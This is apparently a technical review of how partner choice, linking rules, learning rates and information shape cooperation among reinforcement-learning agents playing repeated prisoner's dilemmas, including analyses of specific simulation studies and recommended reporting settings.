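Under Reverse Out-for-Tat, a defector may have to stay with another defector, whose chance of cooperating is 40%, while a cooperator always gets a new partner. The rule punishes defection by as much as Out-for-Tat rewards cooperation, so the learner's incentive to cooperate is the same. But the agents are worse off, because the chance that an agent's second partner cooperates is V lower than under Out-for-Tat, whatever the agent's own x. This reduces the agent's expected payoff by bV, or 0.15 in the example.

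Křivan and Cressman (2020), in *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game*, found the same equivalence in an evolutionary model where each player always cooperates or always defects. For pairs, keeping only defectors together gave exactly the same game as keeping only cooperators together. The best rule for cooperation was to keep all matching pairs together and break up mixed ones. In the two-round calculation for learners, that rule gives 55% after cooperating and 45% after defecting, so ΔG rises to 2bV − 2c, or +0.1. However, a self-interested defector would have no reason to follow the rule.

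### How varied the population must be

Under Out-for-Tat, two-round episodes favour cooperation only if the variance exceeds 2c/b. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, that is about 0.067.

| Population | Variance | ΔG |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates 50% of the time | 0 | −0.2 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Uniform: all probabilities equally common | 0.083 | +0.05 |
| Half always cooperate, half always defect | 0.25 | +0.55 |

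All four populations cooperate 50% of the time on average. If every agent in a population behaves the same way, an agent loses nothing when its partner leaves, because any other partner would be just as good. The threat of separation therefore works only if some partners are better than others.

The variance of a population of probabilities is at most 0.25, so b/4 must exceed 2c, and cooperation can benefit the agent in two-round episodes only if b > 8c. Russell and colleagues give the requirement as b > 4c, which is necessary but too weak. It would be the right limit if the agent incurred c only once. The values used in earlier sections, b = 3 and c = 1, fail even in the most divided population, where ΔG is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. The simulated game is an easy one for cooperation because b is 30c.

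The advantage is largest in a population that does not learn. When x is 0 or 1, the factor x²(1 − x)² is zero, because an agent that never tries the other move cannot discover that it has a higher payoff. Agents with x near 0 or 1 learn very slowly. At the same ΔG, an agent that cooperates 10% of the time changes about one eighth as fast as one that cooperates 50% of the time.

Russell and colleagues prove that if ΔG is positive at the start, cooperation rises under the average equation but never reaches 100%. As agents move towards full cooperation, they become more alike, and learning stops once the variance falls to 2c/b. For the uniform population, solving the equation shows cooperation rising from 50% to about 75%.

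Cooperation stops short of 100% for a similar reason when strategies spread by imitation. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, imposed Out-for-Tat on a population of fixed cooperators and defectors and used the replicator equation. Pairs of cooperators also broke up by chance with probability ρ per round. Cooperation could last only if

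ρ < (b − c)²/(b + c)²

With b = 3 and c = 1, this means pairs of cooperators must last more than four rounds on average. If they last six, the population settles at 82% cooperators, provided it starts with more than about 18%. Full defection is always stable, but full cooperation never is, because a lone defector finds another cooperator to exploit each time one leaves.

### Longer episodes

With more rounds, a good partner can be worth keeping for longer, and the final round, in which cooperating is a pure loss, matters less. Russell and colleagues prove that under both Out-for-Tat and its reverse, cooperating in one round never reduces what an agent can expect from its partners in any later round. The total advantage is therefore at least

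(H − 1)(bV − c) − c

For long episodes, this is positive whenever the variance is clearly above c/b, half the two-round requirement.

Adding one more round can reverse the result. With three rounds under Out-for-Tat, the advantage in the Beta(2,2) population is 0.15x, which is positive for every agent that cooperates at all. The advantage now depends on x because a partnership reaches the third round only if the agent itself cooperates twice. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time therefore gains nine times as much from cooperating more as one that cooperates 10% of the time.

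Under Reverse Out-for-Tat the figure is 0.15(1 − x), so the agents who mostly defect have the strongest reason to change. The two rules are therefore equally good for every learner only when there are two rounds. Longer episodes don't make cooperation pay in a population where everyone has the same x, because all partners are still equally good and ΔG is −Hc.

### How random learning steps create variety

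Simulated learners often start out identical and still end up cooperating, although according to the average equation a population without variance should learn to defect. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of real learning steps, which makes identical agents different.

Suppose everyone cooperates 50% of the time, with b = 3, c = 0.1, H = 2 and a learning rate of 0.01. If an agent happens to cooperate in both rounds with partners who also cooperate, its probability of cooperating rises to 52.2%. If the agent instead defects twice against partners who cooperate, that probability falls to 47.7%. On average, the probability falls by only 0.025 percentage points per episode, so a single random step can be about 90 times larger than the average one.

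Raising the learning rate tenfold makes the average change ten times larger, but it makes the variance added by each random step a hundred times larger. A rough calculation from Russell and colleagues' formulas suggests that, at a learning rate of 0.01, random steps need about 1,000 updates per agent to spread a population of identical agents widely enough to make cooperation advantageous. Even if the advantage of cooperating stayed at −0.2 throughout, average cooperation would fall only to about 28%. At a rate of 0.001, the spreading takes about 100,000 updates, and average cooperation would fall to about 3% by then.

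To follow the whole population, Russell and colleagues add a noise term to the average equation and derive a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes when its members both drift and move at random. They compare its solutions with 30 simulations of 1,000 agents. Each simulation ran for 5 million episodes, or about 5,000 updates per agent, with two rounds per episode and a learning rate of 0.01.

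When the population started from the Beta(2,2) distribution, defection took over under the always-stay and always-switch rules. Under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into one cluster that nearly always cooperated and another that nearly always defected. The average equation alone would have predicted a decline in cooperation here, since ΔG is −0.05 at the start. The Fokker–Planck solutions closely matched the simulations under all four rules, both for this starting distribution and for a uniform and a narrower Beta(3,3) one.

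In another comparison, all agents started at exactly 50% under Out-for-Tat. Raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperating cluster, even when Russell and colleagues adjusted the running time to keep the average amount of learning the same. But the Fokker–Planck equation became less accurate at higher learning rates, where random steps matter most.

The cooperating cluster has not been proved to last. Russell and colleagues prove that the equation with noise has at least one stationary distribution, meaning one that no longer changes. But agents with x equal to 0 or 1 do not move, so any mixture of pure cooperators and pure defectors is stationary, including a population of only defectors. The theorem is therefore compatible with any final level of cooperation. The evidence for the two clusters comes from simulations and numerical solutions of limited length.

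They also prove that cooperation rises for a while if ΔG is positive at the start and the learning rate is low enough. For the uniform population, the bound in their proof is about 0.00004, less than 1/200 of the rate in the simulations. The bound is crude, and cooperation may well rise at much higher rates. The theorem needs a low rate and the simulations need a higher one because they concern different starting points. If the population is already varied enough, agents can learn from the average incentive, which they follow closely at a low rate. Identical agents need the random steps that come with a higher rate to become different.

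The size of the random steps also depends on the baseline, such as the average reward, that many versions of REINFORCE subtract so that only better-than-usual results make a move more likely. Russell and colleagues set the baseline to zero. Because no payoff in their game is negative, an agent becomes more likely to repeat almost anything it does, so agents quickly diverge. Subtracting the average reward would leave ΔG unchanged but shrink the steps, so the same learning rate might no longer be enough to start cooperation.

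Higher learning rates do not help cooperation in general. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied a fixed pair of agents who learn Q-values and remember both players' last moves. Random fluctuations in learning roughly doubled the rate of cooperation, to about 80%, but a small learning rate also favoured cooperation. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports more cooperation at lower learning rates, because smaller updates keep agents from settling on defection too early. In Russell and colleagues' model, a high learning rate helps cooperation only by making agents differ from one another.

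Agents may also learn at different speeds. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents learn how to respond to a partner's last move. Populations with more varied learning rates sustained cooperation at lower ratios of b to c. After random disturbances, populations with varied rates always returned to cooperation, while those with a single rate never did. This mechanism differs from partner choice, but it also suggests that results for identical learners may understate how much cooperation a mixed population can sustain.

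### What the agents cannot choose

The most important assumption is that all agents follow the same imposed linking rule from the start and learn only how often to cooperate. Under Out-for-Tat, the incentive to cooperate comes entirely from the partner's readiness to leave. If partners never left and the agent alone decided whether to stay, it could keep a cooperator after defecting just as easily as after cooperating. Its next partner would then cooperate equally often either way, and ΔG would be −2c again. So leaving defectors gets an agent more cooperative partners but gives it no incentive to cooperate with them.

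Agents also cannot tell one round from another. If they could, they would learn to defect in the last round, where defecting puts no future payoff at risk. Since every partner would defect in that round, keeping one who had cooperated earlier would bring no gain. Agents would therefore learn to defect in the round before as well, and so on back to the first. Křivan and Cressman note that this argument rules out cooperation in a repeated public goods game whose length is fixed and the same for all groups. In Zhang and colleagues' model, partnerships end at random, so agents do not know which round will be the last.

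Russell and colleagues' formula also makes the simplifying assumption that new partners come from the whole population. In a closed population, cooperators who have found each other are not looking for partners. In Zhang and colleagues' example, 82% of all players are cooperators, but only about 54% of those looking for a partner are. Losing a good partner is therefore worse than the formula implies, which strengthens the incentive to cooperate, but a cooperator who is alone also takes longer to find another. Russell and colleagues leave to future work a version in which everyone pairs up at the same time.

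Some evidence suggests that imposed Out-for-Tat also works without these simplifications. Leung and Turrini imposed this rule on 20 Q-learners that paired up among themselves for 20 rounds per episode, with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 from the earlier examples. Defectors dominated at first, but by the end of training more than 80% of agents cooperated. The agents could base their move on their partner's last one, and many learned Tit-for-Tat, so retaliation probably also contributed.

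Whether agents would adopt Out-for-Tat on their own also depends on how much they vary in how often they cooperate. In the Beta(2,2) population, replacing a partner who has just defected raises the chance of meeting a cooperator from 40% to 50%, which is worth 0.3 in the next round when b = 3. Leaving a partner who has just cooperated lowers the chance from 60% to 50%, which loses 0.3. Self-interested agents in a varied population therefore have a reason to learn Out-for-Tat and none to learn its reverse. If all agents cooperate equally often, leaving and staying give the same expected payoff, so agents have nothing to learn about partners until they begin to differ.

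## Training agents to choose moves and partners together

Under Out-for-Tat, agents can benefit from cooperating because partners leave defectors, but the learners in the previous section had to follow that rule from the start. Since 2019, researchers have trained agents that learn whom to play with, and most of these agents also learn how to act.

The experiments share a basic procedure. Each agent has one policy for choosing moves and another for choosing partners. Before each choice, it sees something about the other agent, usually only whether that agent cooperated in its last game. It picks, keeps or leaves a partner, plays, and receives the payoff. It then updates both policies and repeats the process for thousands or millions of episodes. In most experiments, rewards come only from the games, so an agent learns the value of a partner from the payoffs it receives afterwards.

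An agent that sees one past move faces two situations with two possible moves in each, so it has four Q-values. Researchers name its strategy after the move with the higher Q-value in each situation.

| If the partner last cooperated | If the partner last defected | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | Tit-for-Tat |
| Defect | Cooperate | Reverse Tit-for-Tat |
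| Defect | Defect | Always defect |

They sort linking policies the same way, into Out-for-Tat, its reverse, always stay and always switch. These names can exaggerate how consistent an agent is. Under the Boltzmann rule with an exploration rate of 1, an agent whose Q-value for cooperating is 0.1 higher than for defecting in both situations is labelled as always cooperating, but it cooperates only 52% of the time.

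In several of the models, the last move an agent sees from its partner may have been made against another agent. A Tit-for-Tat player then punishes a new partner for defecting against someone else, so defecting can hurt an agent even if it never meets its victim again.

### The first experiment with learned partner choice

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained 20 agents with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. In every round, each agent saw everyone's last move and picked a partner. The partner could not refuse, so a popular agent could play many games in one round. When partners were assigned at random instead, agents soon learned to defect and kept doing so.

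With partner choice, the agents also first learned to defect, because they did not yet know how to use the records. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated and exploit them. Finding cooperators helped defectors as much as it helped other cooperators, as the assortment condition would suggest. But cooperators now played far more games than defectors, and some of those games were with other cooperators.

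From about episode 5,000, agents learned to defect against partners with a record of defecting, and exploitation declined. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome around episode 10,000. By then, 90% of the partners agents picked had cooperated in their last game. After about episode 15,000, most agents played Tit-for-Tat and a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

Tit-for-Tat did not always earn the highest payoff, however. An agent that punishes a defector by defecting has that defection on its own record, so others are less likely to pick it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this loss of partners and at one stage earned the most, while the Tit-for-Tat players kept defectors in check for them.

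Anastassacos and colleagues had their agents choose a random move 5% of the time and a random partner 10% of the time. With more exploration, the population went through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. It failed to reach cooperation when agents explored less, even in twice as many episodes. Exploration helps a lone cooperator among defectors because they occasionally cooperate with it by chance, but in a cooperative population, exploration produces defections that hurt cooperators.

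### Learning whom to leave while copying moves

Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini modelled 1,000 agents, with 30 links each on average, that learn which links to cut but copy one another's moves. The payoffs in the hardest game were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a partner and −1 for being exploited. In that game, agents learned only two linking rules, Out-for-Tat and always staying.

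More than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first 200,000 of a million steps, whatever the timescale ratio. Cooperation then spread and almost all agents kept the rule if links changed fast enough, but if links changed too slowly, defection took over and some agents switched to always staying with their partners. Leung and colleagues call this switch to always staying "loyalty" and describe it as the main obstacle to full cooperation, one that fast rewiring removes.

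Judging from the payoffs, staying may be more a result of defection than a cause. When a link breaks in this model, each of the two agents has a 50% chance of getting a random new partner and otherwise receives 0. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator linked to a defector gets −1 by staying and can expect x − 0.5 by leaving, so leaving is always better. A defector linked to another defector gets 0 by staying and can expect x by leaving. Once everybody defects, x is zero and the two options are equally good. Small differences left over from earlier learning then determine which rule an agent appears to follow. A loyal agent also cannot keep a partner who wants to leave, because either side can cut the link.

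Having to learn the linking rule makes cooperation harder. When Leung and colleagues imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation took over at lower timescale ratios than when agents had to learn it, and the difference grew as the average number of links rose from 10 to 40. Cooperation also did better when agents followed their learned linking preferences strictly but, as in Santos and colleagues' model, responded only weakly to payoffs when copying moves.

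### Learning to leave before learning to cooperate

Leung and Turrini also trained their 20 agents without imposing Out-for-Tat, so the agents learned to choose both their moves and their partners. The agents played in pairs for 20 rounds, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. They always saw their partner's last move, even if the partner was new.

The agents learned to defect within 500 episodes. By episode 3,000, many had learned either to stay with cooperators and leave defectors (Out-for-Tat) or to stay with any partner, and these two rules went on to dominate. Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation spread afterwards. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated after 100,000 episodes, and the figure settled at around 85% in longer runs. About half the agents eventually combined Out-for-Tat with either Tit-for-Tat or unconditional cooperation.

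Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than Tit-for-Tat because its benefit comes in the next game, whereas the benefit of Tit-for-Tat depends on how others respond over many rounds. So agents first learn to leave defectors, which gives their partners a reason to cooperate. Late in training, the agents that still always defected made most of the decisions to switch partners.

### Learning both on a network

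An agent in a pair can escape a defector in one step, but an agent with many neighbours may have dozens to get rid of. In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025) took Pacheco and colleagues' model of forming and breaking links and replaced both the copying and the fixed linking rates with learning. Their agents use Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that values the next situation by the choice the agent actually makes there, even an exploratory one, rather than by the best choice available.

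Training worked as follows.

1. The 100 agents start on a complete network, with 99 neighbours each.
2. Each step is either a game or a link decision. The timescale ratio is the average number of link decisions per game.
3. For a game, the program draws a random agent and one of its neighbours. Each sees the other's last move. The payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, −1 for being exploited, 5 for exploiting and 0 for mutual defection.
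4. For a link decision, it draws any two agents. If they are neighbours, each sees the other's last move, and either can break the link unless it is an agent's last one. If they are not neighbours, each decides on the basis of its own last move, and a link forms only if both agree.
5. An episode contains 1,500 games at every ratio, or about 30 per agent, so that a higher ratio adds link decisions without reducing experience of the game. Agents update their Q-values when the episode ends.

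This linking rule thins the network even before agents learn anything. If every agent answered at random, an existing link would survive a decision, and a missing link would form, a quarter of the time. The network would therefore settle at a quarter of all possible links, or about 25 neighbours per agent. Requiring consent gives agents little protection, because they agree to new links without knowing the other agent's record.

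At a ratio of 1, the agents learned to defect in the first 500 episodes. By episode 7,000, Out-for-Tat had become the main rule for breaking links, and a growing number of agents accepted every new link. Accepting links let defectors find new victims, and it later let cooperators play a larger number of rewarding games. Tit-for-Tat spread quickly between episodes 7,000 and 10,000. More than 80% of agents cooperated by episode 20,000, and eventually all of them did, using a mixture of Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation.

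Fan and colleagues then varied the ratio, with 200 runs of up to 200,000 episodes at each setting.

| Link decisions per game | Link decisions per episode | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (network never changes) | 0 | Below 20% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | About 95% |
| 0.01 | 15 | About 40% |
| 0.06 | 90 | About 40% |
| 0.1 | 150 | 100%, but see below |
| 1 | 1,500 | 100% |

The paper is inconsistent about whether full cooperation occurs at a ratio of 0.1. It reports full cooperation at this ratio when discussing timescales, but lists 0.1 among the ratios without full cooperation when discussing the network. The ratio needed for full cooperation is therefore above 0.06 and at most 1.

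The high cooperation at a ratio of 0.001 is more surprising, since Pacheco and colleagues' imitators behaved as if the network were fixed when links changed that slowly. Fan and colleagues attribute it to agents having fewer neighbours. The number of neighbours fell at every ratio above zero, but it fell most at 0.001. At that ratio, unconditional cooperators and defectors both had few links, while Tit-for-Tat players kept somewhat more. Defectors therefore had few neighbours to exploit and eventually changed their behaviour. At 0.01, defectors still had relatively many neighbours, and cooperation stayed low. At a ratio of 1, unconditional cooperators at first had fewer neighbours than other agents, but caught up with the Tit-for-Tat players once the defectors had disappeared.

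Even at a ratio of 0.001, 200,000 episodes allow about 300,000 link decisions, or 60 for each possible pair, so the network can change completely during training. It hardly changes within any one episode, however, and agents meet the same few neighbours repeatedly. Retaliation therefore probably did more than the threat of separation to make cooperation rewarding.

Fan and colleagues support their explanation with earlier work on imitators, but there is now evidence from learners too. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents on fixed networks. Agents played each game against a random neighbour, with b equal to 5c. When each pair of agents was linked with a probability above 20%, which gives about six neighbours or more, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

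Their explanation starts from a single Tit-for-Tat partner. An agent that cooperates with it loses c now and gains b in the next game, so cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of another game exceeds c/b, here 0.2. An agent that draws one of k neighbours at random has a 1/k chance of drawing the same one next time, so the limit would be five neighbours. This is only a rough guide, because agents in the experiment saw an opponent's last move against anyone, so other neighbours could retaliate too.

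Son and colleagues also found more defection when they rewired networks to shorten the paths between agents without changing the number of links. They suggest that defection spreads faster when agents are fewer steps apart. But this rewiring also breaks up groups of agents who are all linked to one another, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### A similar dip when agents replace neighbours

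Weng and Lee also found that cooperation can be lowest when agents replace neighbours at an intermediate speed. Their agents could do so every round, every 100 rounds or every 10,000 rounds. The main simulations had 50,000 agents with an average of four links each, though a few agents had very many. With replacement every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply once b dropped below about 7.7c. With replacement every 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered in the easier games.

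Weng and Lee attribute this recovery to the better information agents get from longer intervals between opportunities to leave, since they judge a neighbour by everything they have earned from it since the last opportunity. Sparser networks cannot explain the recovery, because agents replace each link they break. Well-connected agents were the most stable cooperators when replacement was either very frequent or very rare, but lost this advantage at the intermediate speed.

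Weng and Lee compared several ways of breaking and replacing links at b = 6.6c. When new neighbours were chosen at random, Q-learners cooperated more than agents using Bush–Mosteller learning, an older method in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat a choice if its payoff exceeds a set target. Both kinds of learner cooperated less at intermediate speeds. When Q-learners instead looked for cooperators or for agents like themselves, cooperation stayed above 80% at every speed.

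Agents that broke links at random but replaced them with links to cooperators also reached nearly full cooperation, provided they could do so every round. Agents with a good rule for finding new partners can therefore reach high cooperation without learning whom to leave. If a study supplies such a rule, high cooperation is weak evidence that learning to choose links helps.

### What agents know about one another

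In the experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues and by Leung and Turrini, every agent's last move was public. Leung, Turrini and colleagues tested how much of this information agents need. They trained 30 agents who picked partners as in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment, but each agent remembered only the last move each of the others had made against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% of games when only the agent who had picked the partner used the game to update its policy for choosing partners, and rose above 40% when both agents did.

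Private memory weakens the incentive to cooperate because an agent that exploits one partner still looks trustworthy to everyone else. It also makes agents cautious. They picked only 1.5 different partners per episode on average, and had outdated information when a familiar partner changed its behaviour.

Leung and colleagues then added a random observer to each game, who recorded both players' moves. In a round, each of the 30 agents picks one partner, so on average, an agent plays two games and observes one. This gives it four pieces of information per round instead of two, and the extra two can be about agents it would never have picked. With observers, agents picked an average of 4.26 different partners per episode. Averaged over 20 runs, training went through four phases.

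| Episodes | Outcome of games |
|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | Exploitation was most common, followed by mutual cooperation |
| 1,000–12,500 | Mutual defection fell sharply; exploitation and mutual cooperation were about equally common |
| 12,500–17,000 | Mutual cooperation grew quickly as Tit-for-Tat spread |
| After 17,000 | More than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation |

In a separate test without observers, agents had access to public information with a fixed probability and otherwise relied on their own experience. A probability of 30% was enough for about 85% mutual cooperation. At a probability of 80%, the agents did as well as with full public information. Partial information is effective because a defector cannot tell which of its future partners will know what it has done.

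One observer per game helps less in a larger population. With 50 agents, each still gets four pieces of information per round but has 49 others to keep track of, so its records are older on average. Mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, and adding a second observer per game raised it back above 90%.

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed all information about newcomers from Leung and Turrini's model of pairs. Each agent has one set of Q-values for its first game with a partner and another for all later games with that partner. Within 100 episodes, the agents learned to defect in the first game. Most then learned to stay with their partner after that game, since a new partner would probably defect as well. Others learned to leave a partner who had cooperated, before it could retaliate.

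In later games with the same partner, agents gradually learned Out-for-Tat, and then Tit-for-Tat or unconditional cooperation. Learning took much longer than with public records. Cooperation stabilised only after about a million episodes and reached about 75% after five million, averaged over 20 runs.

Defecting in the first round with each new partner makes it less profitable to exploit one partner after another, because every new partnership starts with a low payoff. If all agents defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, each agent in a pair that stays together for 20 rounds earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58, or 2.9 per round. An agent that also defects in the second round earns 1 and then 5, loses its partner and starts again. It averages 3 per round, which is slightly more than 2.9, so one opening defection is not enough to deter exploitation.

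Tit-for-Tat can make up the difference, because it answers the opening defection with another one, so the exploiter does not get the payoff of 5. But two Tit-for-Tat players who both open with defection will keep defecting until one of them explores. Agents that cooperate unconditionally from the second game on, and stay after being exploited once, can get cooperation started with a Tit-for-Tat partner. The population ended up with a mixture of both strategies.

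Russell and colleagues gave agents a third set of Q-values so that they could treat the first, second and later games differently. Most learned to defect in both of the first two. Two opening defections strongly deter serial exploitation, which then earns only 7/3 (about 2.3) per round, compared with 2.8 for staying and cooperating. But mutual cooperation was only about 60% after ten million episodes. Russell and colleagues argue that the greater variety of strategies and frequent partner changes made it harder to learn which partners were worth keeping. Another likely reason is that every new partnership now includes two rounds of defection instead of one.

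More information can also reduce cooperation. In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose partners freely and showed them the other agent's last one, five or ten moves. In half of the settings, agents could also see who the other agent was when deciding how to play. Without identities, the number of moves shown made no significant difference to the final level of mutual cooperation. With identities and only one past move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. With identities and five or ten moves, it was above 50%, which was not significantly different from the settings without identities.

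Son and colleagues explain the drop by how much each agent has to learn. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it mainly plays with the partner it picked and only has to learn to defect against that one. Many agents choose to play with a cooperator, so it has to learn to retaliate against each of them separately. A longer record helps the cooperator respond to how others behave instead of who they are.

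Longer records also slowed cooperation. Without identities, mutual cooperation peaked after about 100,000 rounds when agents saw five or ten moves, compared with about 50,000 when they saw one. A longer record lets defectors distinguish an unconditional cooperator, who has almost never defected, from a Tit-for-Tat player, who has sometimes retaliated, and so choose to exploit the unconditional cooperator.

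### What to report about a training experiment

Cooperation can depend heavily on settings that look like technical details, so a reader needs to know at least the following.

| Setting | What to state | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Whose moves agents see, how many, and whether they recognise individuals or know a newcomer's record | One observer per game raised mutual cooperation from just over 40% to over 90% (Leung, Turrini and colleagues) |
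| Consent rule | Who can end a link, who can refuse one, and what they know when they decide | Random answers under Fan and colleagues' rule would remove three quarters of the links |
| Timescale ratio | Link decisions per game, the number of possible links, and how often agents update their policies | Cooperation was 95%, 40% and 100% at ratios of 0.001, 0.01 and 1 (Fan and colleagues) |
| Exploration | The rule, its rate for moves and for partners, and any change during training | Raising random choices from 1% to 5% kept mutual cooperation below 80% (Leung, Turrini and colleagues) |
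| Learning rate | The rate for each policy and how the researchers chose it | Doubling it from 0.005 to 0.01 also kept mutual cooperation below 80% (Leung, Turrini and colleagues) |
| Population size | The number of agents and of partners each can have | Going from 30 to 50 agents lowered mutual cooperation to about 85% (Leung, Turrini and colleagues) |
| Number of runs | How many runs, how long they lasted and how the results varied | An average of 40% can describe very different sets of runs |

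The effect of the exploration rate depends on the scale of the Q-values. Fan and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule with a rate of 1, at which Kianercy and Galstyan's agents would cooperate 30% of the time through exploration alone. But Kianercy and Galstyan's Q-values estimate the payoff of a single round, while Fan and colleagues' add up rewards over the rest of an episode. The gaps between Fan and colleagues' Q-values can therefore be much larger, so the same rate can produce far fewer random choices.

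Researchers should also say how they chose their settings. Leung, Turrini and colleagues tried learning and exploration rates between 0.001 and 0.05 and used the best combination. Leung and Turrini searched for a learning rate in a similar way. The levels of cooperation they report may therefore be close to the best their models can produce.

The number of runs matters most where cooperation is neither near zero nor near 100%. Fan and colleagues' 40% could mean that agents cooperated 40% of the time in every run, or that 80 of the 200 runs ended in full cooperation and the other 120 in full defection. In the first case, cooperators and defectors coexist. In the second, chance events early in training decide the outcome, and a researcher who ran the model only once or twice might see only cooperation or only defection. Weng and Lee mention both 30 runs and five runs for the same comparison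 of linking rules, so it is unclear how certain those results are. The length of a run can matter just as much. If Leung and Turrini had stopped after 3,000 episodes, they would have found a population that mostly defected.

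## Testing what causes the cooperation in a simulation

In most of the populations in the previous section, agents learned both to leave defectors and to retaliate against them. Either habit could explain why cooperation then rose, and relinking also has side effects, such as leaving agents with fewer partners. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change one part of the model at a time. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) did this in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using the smallest possible network, two agents joined by one link.

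### Two agents and one link

Each agent uses one neural network to choose its moves and another to decide whether to accept a link with the other agent. Both networks learn Q-values, and the agents share nothing. Before choosing, an agent sees both agents' last moves, whether they were linked in the previous step, and whether they could change the link in that step. The link exists only while both agents accept it, so either can end it.

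Linked agents play a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, exploiting the other agent gives 2, being exploited gives −1 and mutual defection gives 0. The isolation payoff is also 0. Each episode starts with the agents linked and lasts 10 steps, and each run has 200,000 episodes. Ueshima and colleagues did 15 runs for each condition and measured the share of steps in which the agents were linked and both cooperated.

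Depending on the condition, the agents could change the link at every step, every second step or never. In some conditions, one agent always cooperated or always played Tit-for-Tat, but still learned when to link. In another, one agent learned its moves but followed a fixed linking rule. It linked if the other agent had just cooperated and cut the link if the other agent had just defected. Ueshima and colleagues call this rule ostracism. It is the version of Out-for-Tat that considers only the partner's move.

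| | Link never changes | Every second step | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents learn everything | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |
| One always cooperates | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation falls after about 100,000 episodes, then recovers |
| One plays Tit-for-Tat | Most runs reach cooperation | Most runs reach it, but more slowly | Cooperation comes quickly and lasts |
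| One has the ostracism rule | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation | No lasting cooperation |

Two agents that learned everything from scratch did not use the link to discriminate between cooperation and defection. When they could change the link every second step, they chose to have it 84.6% of the time after the other agent had cooperated and 85.3% of the time after the other agent had defected. A defector gets 2 or 0 from a game and 0 from isolation, so it never gains by cutting the link.

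An unconditional cooperator gains 1 from a game with a cooperator and loses 1 to a defector, so being selective about its partners can raise its payoff. When it could change the link at every step, it chose the link 63.4% of the time after the other agent cooperated and 39.9% of the time after the other agent defected.

These averages are too close together to explain the cooperation. If the other agent always wants the link, that agent earns 0.634 × 1 = 0.63 per step by always cooperating and 0.399 × 2 = 0.80 by always defecting. Cooperating would earn at least as much as defecting only if the cooperator linked to cooperators at least twice as often as to defectors. The averages probably combine runs in which the cooperator learned to do this with runs in which it did not. Results for each run would show whether they do.

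When the agents could change the link only every second step, the unconditional cooperator mostly chose isolation. It chose the link 32.7% of the time after the learner cooperated and 28.5% after the learner defected. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that agents need enough opportunities to relink before they learn to be selective. The timing suggests a more specific reason, because the agents decided on the link at the start of steps 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and saw only the moves from the step before. Moves in even-numbered steps therefore never affected a link decision, and the learner could defect in them without risking the link.

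With a Tit-for-Tat player, retaliation was enough to produce cooperation in most runs, and relinking at every step mainly made cooperation emerge faster. Relinking every second step slowed it down. Ueshima and colleagues suggest that agents who cut the link early get a payoff of 0 whatever move they choose, and so learn little about how to play.

### What the learned links contributed

In another test, Ueshima and colleagues let the agents change the link at every step but set the learning rate of the linking networks to zero, so the agents kept linking at random. Mutual cooperation almost disappeared, both with an unconditional cooperator and with a Tit-for-Tat player. The opportunity to relink therefore does not help unless agents learn how to use it.

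This test also reduces the number of games. If each agent wants the link half the time, they are linked in only a quarter of steps, so they play 2.5 games per episode on average and mutual cooperation cannot exceed 25% of steps. With an unconditional cooperator, cooperation also collapsed when the link was permanent and the agents played all ten games, so the missing games are not the main problem. The gain from relinking must have come from what the agents learned about linking. With a Tit-for-Tat player, a permanent link was enough for cooperation, so the random interruptions themselves reduced it.

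Giving one agent the ostracism rule did not produce cooperation either. That agent was free to defect, and both agents soon did. Two defectors lose nothing when their link is cut, because they get 0 with or without it. The threat to leave can deter an agent from defecting only if that agent benefits from the link.

Ueshima and colleagues conclude that agents must learn ostracism, starting from a tendency to cooperate. Their results show that a cooperator is needed, but not that it has to learn ostracism. They tested an agent that followed a fixed ostracism rule but learned whether to cooperate, and an agent that always cooperated but learned whom to leave. They did not test an agent that always cooperates and follows the ostracism rule from the start. Over ten steps, a learner would earn 10 by always cooperating with such an agent and at most 2 by always defecting. Cooperation would probably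 emerge faster with this agent than with a cooperator that has to learn whom to leave.

### Why populations can cooperate from scratch

Populations of 20 to 100 agents have learned to cooperate with no fixed cooperator among them. Anastassacos and colleagues also trained two agents that could not change partners, and both learned to defect every time. The pair and population experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different outcomes.

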